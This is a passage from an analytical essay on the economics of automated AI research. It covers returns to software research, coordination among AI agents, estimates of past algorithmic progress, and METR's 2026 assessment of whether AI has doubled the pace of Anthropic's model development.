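In the first case, P keeps up with the workforce and makes no difference. In the second, P falls behind the workforce but still grows faster than the difficulty of the research, so progress accelerates more gradually. In the third, P only just keeps up with the difficulty. Automation may still have made growth much faster than when people did the research, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising. If P grew by a factor of less than 1.5 per doubling, progress would slow.

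This weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Trammell agrees that the opposite finding would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. But the favourable finding is no longer enough to predict one, because we also need to know how fast P rises. Trammell thinks P has generally kept up with research effort. If so, we can learn little from the historical data about what happens when it doesn't. Chan and colleagues likewise note that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few percent a year.

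Trammell makes a good case that some limit exists, but gives no estimate of where it lies. The limit might hold back the first million AI researchers, or it might become important only after AI had advanced enormously. The assumption that researchers beyond the limit add nothing is also crude, since some would presumably find useful work.

### Why AI teams may coordinate better

Copies of a model start with the same weights (the internal numbers set by training), and a company can give them the same text to work from. They can also share code and experiment logs, and they don't need years of education. Trammell therefore expects that moving from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time jump in P. But the workforce would also grow, from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions, so even a thousandfold rise in P might only offset that growth.

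AI researchers could improve their own coordination, for instance by writing better software for assigning projects or learning to summarise thousands of experiments for one another. This would raise P further, but finding those improvements is itself research and faces the same limits.

Trammell also points out that AI can speed up research without adding researchers. Each copy may become more intelligent and gain better research taste. Copies also won't leave to start rival companies, and some growth models suggest that retaining researchers in this way would help progress considerably. Today's copies share many blind spots, but Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams.

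### Testing larger and larger teams

Trammell proposes testing how much larger teams help by giving increasing numbers of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much progress each team makes in a fixed period and find the size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would then give the teams better coordination tools and see whether that size increases.

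Suppose adding agents beyond 100 no longer speeds up progress. If better tools raise that limit to 10,000, P can grow quickly, which makes the first two cases more likely. If the limit hardly moves despite a lot of work on the tools, the third case becomes more likely. If progress is still rising strongly at the largest team size tested, the experiment shows only that the limit is higher.

A larger team may also make less progress per agent because it has used up the easy ideas. To separate this from the effect of working in parallel, researchers could compare 100 agents working for ten days with 1,000 agents working for one day. Both teams do 1,000 agent-days of work, so if the larger team achieves less, its size or lack of time is probably the reason. Each agent would need the same computing power per day in both teams, because otherwise the larger team might do worse for lack of chips.

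Without new experiments, past improvements to NanoGPT could provide evidence about how much AI research must be done in sequence. If most of them work independently of each other, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If many are useful only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

Small models train quickly, however, so experiments with NanoGPT would reveal more about coordination than about the delays in training the largest models. To track those delays, Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

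## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves

Even with all the chips it wanted and perfectly coordinated AI researchers, a laboratory's progress could slow down because each improvement takes more work than the last. But each improvement also gives the laboratory more or better AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

### The idea-production equation

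Economists usually model this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use in *Estimating Idea Production*, it is

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, I is research input and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ again determines the gain from adding researchers, and β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research input stays the same, every doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by about 29%.

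Now suppose AI takes over all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of I gives

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

The returns to software research, r, equal λ divided by β. As software improves, growth speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1. This version of the equation leaves out experiment compute and sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it makes an explosion look easier than it would be.

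Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling of software efficiency multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. If β is 0.86, then r is about 0.7 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.26), a fall of about 16%. The table shows how many times software efficiency would double in each case if the first doubling after full automation took a month.

| Months since full automation | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
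|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 12 | 23.5 |
| 24 | 9.7 | 24 | no finite answer |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months. In this explosion, progress would keep getting faster until the software reached some limit, which real software would do before the 15 months were up.

If r is 0.7, progress speeds up only temporarily. Software becomes about 107 times as efficient in the first year, but improves only eightfold in the second and about fourfold in the third. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, which is also fourfold a year. By the third year, software would be improving no faster than before AI took over the research, although it would have improved more than 3,000-fold over the three years.

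A burst and an explosion would be hard to tell apart at first. After three months, the two cases differ by little more than half a doubling, and in both, progress has recently become several times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with another model, whose "recursive reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In that model, making research generally more productive speeds up progress without affecting whether progress amplifies itself. The same is true of θ here, because it doesn't appear in the condition λ > β. A company can therefore progress very quickly with r below one, or pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

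Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. Forethought calculates that at an r of 0.7 each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, compared with 20% in the example above. The difference arises because Forethought ignores duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to one. More duplication makes an explosion more gradual but a burst longer.

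### If r is close to one

When r is exactly one, the two effects cancel and software efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. When r is close to one, growth stays nearly exponential for a long time. If λ is 0.6 and r is 1.05, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only 2%, so the growth rate takes about 35 doublings to double. If r is 0.95, the growth rate halves after about 32 doublings. In either case, efficiency would have to rise more than a billionfold, and software would probably reach a limit first.

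When r is this close to one, whether it is above or below one matters less than how fast progress is when automation is complete. A modest increase in the supply of chips could also outweigh the difference between an r slightly above one and an r slightly below it.

It would be a coincidence if r were almost exactly one. Forethought suggests that people might keep progress near a steady rate anyway, by adding barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Governments or companies would have to notice the acceleration in time, which could be difficult, judging by the first few months in the table.

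### Estimates from past research

We don't have to wait for automated research to estimate r. If research input and software efficiency have both been growing at steady rates, the rise in I^λ must have just offset the fall in A^(−β). It follows that

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

If efficiency doubles twice while research input doubles once, r is 2. Erdil and colleagues call calculating r from this ratio a naive method that gives rough estimates, and they develop statistical methods that also allow for random variation in progress.

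Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to measure research input, and estimated that r was between 0.8 and 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile). A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which counted published papers, also put the central estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models above one.

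Forethought also gives a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm in one survey became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, but Forethought warns against putting much trust in it, and it isn't obvious that the growth in either group matches the growth in people who invent algorithms.

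Forethought first raises these figures, which mostly cover the efficiency of training. Other improvements, such as better tools around a model or ways of running it faster, multiply those gains, and Forethought thinks this might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software research also gives models new abilities, which might raise r by another factor of two. With these additions, its best guess for r is about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which an automated laboratory on fixed hardware would lack.

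Each of these adjustments is large enough to move most of the estimates across the threshold. An r of 1.4 becomes 2.8 if we double it for new abilities and 0.7 if we halve it for fixed hardware. The estimates for past software come from data, but the conclusion about an explosion therefore depends mostly on judgement. Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely" and says we can't be confident either way, which seems about as strong a conclusion as a range of 0.5 to 2 can support.

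### What counts as research

Small changes in what we count as research can also move r across the threshold. In computer chess, an example from Erdil and colleagues, we could count only the people working on the best chess programs, or everyone working on programs that play games. In a new field, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts small. Suppose chess software doubled in efficiency every two years. If the narrow group also doubled every two years and the wider group every four, r would be 1 by the narrow count and 2 by the wide one.

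Ideas also spread between fields. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a model's layers and owe a lot to work on image recognition. A count of papers about language leaves that work out, but a count that included all papers on image recognition would add many that had nothing to do with language models.

Ideally, we could try several measures of research effort and keep the one that best predicted progress. Erdil and colleagues report that this often fails, because no measure predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. This can happen even if research matters, because efficiency and research effort have both tended to rise fairly smoothly, and two smooth trends contain little information about which caused the other or whether something else caused both.

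Measuring the inputs of one company gives a lower estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute has a weight of two thirds, research input grew a little over threefold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold, so r is just below one. With compute held fixed, it is about a third. However, OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which probably grew more slowly than the company. Counting that research would lower the growth of research input and raise r.

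### Where past software gains came from

Growth in software efficiency is no easier to measure. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated which algorithms were responsible by replacing some components of small modern models with older ones and measuring how much more compute the models then needed.

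Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so estimates that multiply the benefits of individual discoveries can be much too high. Even after allowing for other innovations from published research, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models.

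They attribute most of the rest to the transformer and to a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The benefits of both grow with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the typical training run for notable models in 2023, which was far smaller than the largest, they estimate a gain of 352 times from the transformer, 3.7 times from the better rule and 2.6 times from everything else they included, or about 3,360 times in total. Counted in doublings, the transformer and the new rule account for 88% of this gain.

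Because developers were using about four times as much compute every year, measured efficiency could rise without any new ideas. In one of the paper's examples, a series of increasingly large transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary transformer.

This could greatly reduce r on fixed hardware, though the size of the reduction depends on the hardware. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over the period of perhaps 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, so for the same research input r would be less than a third as large.

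A laboratory that could already do training runs of that typical 2023 size in 2012 would have gained about 11.7 doublings of efficiency, which lowers r by only about a fifth. But more than eight of those doublings would have come from a single invention, the transformer, and everything else would have improved efficiency only about tenfold in 11 years. A steady growth rate describes such uneven progress badly. An automated laboratory might find the next transformer in its first month, or spend years making small improvements.

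These figures have several limitations. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate the trend far beyond that size. Researchers have also put much more work into scaling transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test different training data, and their study ends before reasoning models, which by one estimate were worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

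Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithms worked best at large scale, and use an extreme example to show what this could mean. Suppose a model's ability is T × A, where T is training compute and A is the quality of its algorithms, but raising A above T has no effect. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles the model's ability, and raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing. In that case, even a very capable automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would soon invent algorithms that need more compute than it has.

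They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that would only help if computing power stopped growing. If chips became scarce, researchers might turn to such methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible but hard to test, because compute grew throughout the period on record. On the other side, Forethought suggests that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new supply of easy ideas, which a laboratory with fixed hardware wouldn't get.

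### The limits of fixed hardware

Even if r is above one today, it can't stay there forever. A given set of chips can do only so many calculations a second, and presumably there is a best possible way to use them. Close to that limit, more research would achieve almost nothing, so r would fall towards zero. Once r dropped below one, the explosion would begin to slow down.

The distance to the limit therefore matters as much as the present value of r. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in seven and a half months. With r at 0.7, this takes almost 26 months. If the limit were 1,000 times the starting efficiency, the explosion and the burst would both reach it, about a year and a half apart. Both would take somewhat longer in practice, since progress would slow near the limit. If the limit were a billion times the starting efficiency, the explosion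 would reach it in 13 months, and the burst would need decades.

Forethought sees no reason to think the limit is only slightly above the first systems that can automate AI research. Humans were the first species on Earth that could do science, and a cleverer one may be possible. The first AI systems to match human researchers will probably also take far more computation to train than a person's brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient ways to learn exist.

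The comparison with the brain is good evidence that there is a lot of room for improvement, but not evidence of how hard the improvements are to find. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, and some of the brain's methods may not work well on computer chips. The value of r could well fall below one long before software approaches any physical limit. Most existing estimates come from the early years of modern AI, when there were presumably more easy ideas left.

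Progress can also speed up briefly and then stall because AI improves only part of the software, such as the low-level code that runs on chips. Suppose an algorithm has two necessary parts that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole algorithm becomes not quite twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt and think it very likely that AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. For instance, AI might help more with making models cheaper to run, where results are easy to check, than with designing new kinds of model.

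### How strong the loop is now

All this concerns a future in which AI does the research by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people are still involved. In their model, progress accelerates without additional staff or chips if

r × (effect of ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on ability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The calculation sets r to one because software efficiency and research input have both been growing about threefold a year. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Each additional ECI point then has to increase research effort by about 15%. Over 4.5 points, that is roughly a doubling, as expected, because when r is one, each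 doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last.

They then compare this with what Anthropic has reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated in the March 2026 survey, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Each doubling of efficiency would then increase research effort by only about half, when it needs to double, so the loop would be a little over half as strong as it has to be.

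The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and with Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain, the increase per point falls below 6%. The 9% also covers only labour, while research effort includes experiment compute, which AI doesn't increase in the same way. If labour has a weight of one third, even a fourfold gain in labour adds only about 3% to research effort per point.

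On the other hand, the threshold may be too high. It depends on r. The same paper cites an estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research input still grows threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, which the reported 9% would already exceed. But research input may also be growing faster. OpenAI says the compute it uses to run models for internal coding has grown much faster than the rest of its research compute, and counting that growth would lower r again.

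The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. As a made-up example, if the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised that to 4 times, the later gain would be about 14% per point, almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is growing. They note that when Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

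One experiment suggests that AI research still runs into diminishing returns quickly. METR had agents try to make NanoGPT train faster. Based on interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, with agents quickly collecting the ones within reach. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and a more capable model may be able to find harder improvements.

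In METR's summary of the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their numbers fit that caution. The calculation is more useful for showing which measurements would change the answer than as evidence that the loop is still too weak.

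The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so passing the threshold would not guarantee that AI became better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which models rapidly improve at optimising algorithms and other work that is easy to check, while abilities that matter more to the rest of the economy improve slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, although a narrow system might also discover something that helped much more widely, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

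Conversely, a software loop that is too weak to cause an explosion by itself may still contribute to one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models research in other fields and the extra investment that a growing economy can pay for. Growth in the model becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. An r below one therefore counts against a software-only intelligence explosion, but not necessarily against a slower one that also needs more chips.

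### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think we have learned most of what we can about r from theory and old data, and they call for experiments. Researchers could vary training data and algorithms separately to measure how much each contributes to software progress. They could also run the experiments already suggested for compute, such as randomly assigning teams different budgets. Ho and Whitfill don't expect this to settle the question. Only a few companies can afford to test a method at the largest scale, and good data won't help much if the equation itself is wrong.

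One reader of their essay suspected that existing machine learning research had already done most of this. They would rather study what prevents AI from automating real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job.

The work of Gundlach and colleagues is a good answer to the first doubt. Their experiments used small models and well-known algorithms, yet challenged the common assumption that an algorithm helps equally at every scale. The reader's alternative, studying what stops AI from doing research, is worthwhile and would help us predict when automation will arrive. But it answers a different question, because a laboratory with perfect AI researchers could still run out of easy ideas.

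AI companies already have some of the missing evidence, so gathering it needs no experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. The researchers could find no public data on how much of that spending goes to running models.

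## Has progress sped up? The evidence from Anthropic in 2026

A feedback loop too weak to keep progress accelerating could still have made it faster already. The best evidence that this has happened is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative.

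### What METR saw

METR had access to internal information at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company showed METR its unreleased models' benchmark scores and internal data on training, and that Anthropic's researchers helped interpret the figures. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data, employee surveys and roughly 15 interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results for them.

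METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

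There is some reason to trust that judgement. METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, and its staff later gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group it surveyed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A finding that surprises the people who make it is less likely to be wishful thinking. But they could still have misread the data, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

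### How much faster the scores are rising

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, says the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal index to the public one, so we can't compare their scores directly.

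Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a common version of it:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here P is a model's chance of answering a question correctly, θ is its ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests.

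Anthropic and METR plot each model's score against time and fit a line with a bend in it to look for an acceleration. In METR's main analysis, the line is 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated a slope of about 13.6 points a year for its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. If that was the earlier rate, scores are now rising by about 26 points a year, and a year of progress at the earlier rate takes a little over six months.

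The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale is also uncertain, because ability has no natural unit. If we assume that the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty, recent models seem to have improved by more. Different assumptions about this spacing give accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well.

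The AECI data alone therefore don't establish a doubling. METR's overall estimate also draws on evidence the public can't see. Even with that evidence, the team was not unanimous, and METR said a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have been surprising.

### AI's share of the increase

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

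We can use the 80% figure to estimate how fast progress would be with AI's help but without the other changes. If the pace doubled and the effects of the different causes add, the estimate is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times the old pace. But the effects probably multiply, since AI also helps the newly hired staff. In that case AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. If we start from the 1.9 in the AECI data, both methods give about 1.7.

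If METR's central estimates are right, AI alone has therefore made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. With the same 80% share, the second method gives 1.2 times if the total acceleration is 1.3 times, and 2.4 times if it is three times.

### Anthropic's own estimate and its threshold

Anthropic's public estimate was lower a few months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under a factor of two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report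 that one leading indicator implied a speedup of a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Such a small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

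METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. The August report was the second on which METR and Anthropic differed. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size and framing of the staff survey, and said the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

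In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show it already has. This is plausible but not certain, because METR's baseline is the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If progress was faster than average for part of that period, doubling the average would fall short of the threshold. It's also unclear how to apply the policy if AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast and other changes account for the rest of the speedup.

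### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Cotra's estimate that AI multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold takes three steps from METR's finding, and each adds an assumption.

The first step converts overall progress into software progress. Suppose training compute grows by c doublings a year and software efficiency by a. Effective compute then grows by c + a doublings. If c stays the same and the total doubles, software has to grow by 2(c + a) − c doublings, so it must speed up by a factor of

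2 + c/a

The factor is 3 if compute and software contributed equally before, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as compute, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. For the 1.7 times that we can attribute to AI, the factor is between about 2.05 and 2.4, so Cotra is right to extend the range down to 2.

In the second step, Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as equally important and so squares the speedup, which gives four to nine times the labour. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions, using the formula from the discussion of compute, where ρ describes how easily labour can replace chips:

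| Assumption | Software 2x as fast | Software 2.5x as fast | Software 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour matters twice as much as compute (ρ = 0) | 2.8x labour | 4x | 5.2x |
| They matter equally (ρ = 0) | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| Compute matters twice as much (ρ = 0) | 8x | 16x | 27x |
| They matter equally, ρ = −0.5 | 5.8x | 14x | 42x |
| They matter equally, ρ = −1 | unlimited | impossible | impossible |

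The uplift could be anywhere from about three to more than 40, even if METR is exactly right about the pace. Greenblatt's estimate of about five, which Redwood Research published in the spring, falls between the first two rows.

If chips and researchers were complements as strong as the last row assumes, no amount of extra labour could have made software progress 2.5 times as fast. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the most severe compute bottleneck. It is not conclusive, because AI may also have helped researchers get more useful experiments out of the same chips, which would raise the limit on how fast software can progress.

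In the third step, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers now use up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips offset the loss of easy ideas at the old pace, but AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace.

The size of this adjustment depends on how long AI has been speeding up research, and on r, the returns to software research. Suppose software used to become three times as efficient each year, but has progressed 2.5 times as fast for the past three months. It would now be about 0.6 doublings ahead of its old trend. If r is 1 and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the labour needed rises from 6.3 times to about 14 times. If r is 2, it rises only to about 9.4 times, close to Cotra's answer.

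If AI alone had sustained the faster pace for a full year, the necessary uplift would be about 32 at an r of 2 and about 170 at an r of 1. Nobody at Anthropic has reported an uplift close to either figure. Cotra's figure therefore makes more sense if AI became the main cause of the faster pace only recently, as METR believes.

### The staff's estimate of 12 times

Cotra points out that the answer of ten "lines up surprisingly well" with what Anthropic's staff report. In October, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But Brinsa explains that this figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

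The match is only weak evidence. As in the earlier surveys, staff may have overstated their gains or counted work they would not have done without AI. In the spring, staff put their gain at about four times, while Kwa (2026) gave a central estimate of 2.5 times, based on how much code they produced. If staff overstated their October gain by the same proportion, the true figure would be about 7.5 times rather than 12. That is still within Cotra's range before the third step, but the range is wide enough to include many other figures.

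The rise from four in March to 12 in October is more interesting, because it is hard to explain by exaggeration alone unless people began to exaggerate three times as much. But the two polls used different methods, and the October poll was about a model that outsiders have not been able to test.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, which would produce better models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, which offers some support for a further speedup. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at a shortage of experiments, a lack of good ideas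 or something else.

We can roughly estimate what compounding would require. If software keeps progressing at 2.5 times its old rate for another year, it will move a further 2.4 doublings ahead of its old trend. With equal weights on labour and compute, AI's contribution to labour would have to grow about 27-fold if r is 1, or about fivefold if r is 2, to maintain that pace, and by more to increase it.

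Taken at face value, the staff's answers imply that AI's contribution tripled in the seven months to October, equivalent to growing six- to sevenfold in a year. That would be slightly more than enough if r is 2 and far too little if r is 1. These numbers are too rough for a forecast, but they show that the extrapolation depends on favourable returns to research as well as rapidly improving models, and researchers have been unable to measure those returns well.

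A longer record would help distinguish the two cases. AECI scores will continue along the steeper straight line if the pace has settled at about twice the old rate, but will curve upwards if the acceleration is compounding. One year of data is not enough to show such a curve clearly, especially when the estimate of a single change in slope ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

### One large model or a lasting change

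The strongest argument against an acceleration used to be that the evidence for it came from a single model. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the trend line for earlier Anthropic models, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. But Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, scored only about one point above it, within the margin of error.

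*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that model size could explain the jump in scores. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. If Anthropic simply trained a bigger model than usual, its models' scores would jump once and then go back to rising more slowly, without its researchers having become more productive.

Such a jump could account for a good part of the apparent acceleration. In a year with 13.6 points of normal progress and one jump of 5.8 points, scores rise by 19.4 points, or 1.4 times as much as usual. This is less than METR's figure of 1.9 but well within the range that its alternative analyses produced.

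The newer models make the explanation less convincing. Mowshowitz says that a single step at Mythos Preview fits the public models but not the internal ones. Adding recent models raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9, and METR thought these models made a lasting change more plausible. METR also looked at Anthropic's training compute and ruled out faster growth as the cause, which is evidence against a second jump in model size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable public figures that others could use to check METR's conclusion.

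### A slow start or a change in training

The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so even a return to normal progress would have looked like a speedup.

Progress had already sped up during that period for reasons other than automated research. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared several trends on four measures of ability and tested how well each trend predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best description was one trend line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Epoch AI noted that, at about the same time, companies had also begun using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

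Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, about 11 months into METR's 19-month baseline period. If progress was twice as fast from then on, the baseline average would be about 1.4 times the original pace. Progress at the same faster rate after October 2025 would then look like a further 1.4-fold speedup, even though nothing had changed that month. A careful analysis could detect this from the curve before October, and METR may have done so. But the baseline period includes only a handful of Anthropic models, so it would be hard to tell a gradual change from a sudden one.

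A switch to a new training method, rather than automated research, could explain an acceleration, but it cannot easily explain one that continues to grow. Companies can make the switch only once, and the easiest gains from the new method should come early.

### Benchmarks and other companies

All of these figures describe progress on well-specified tasks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly involve mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of data on models that predate reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

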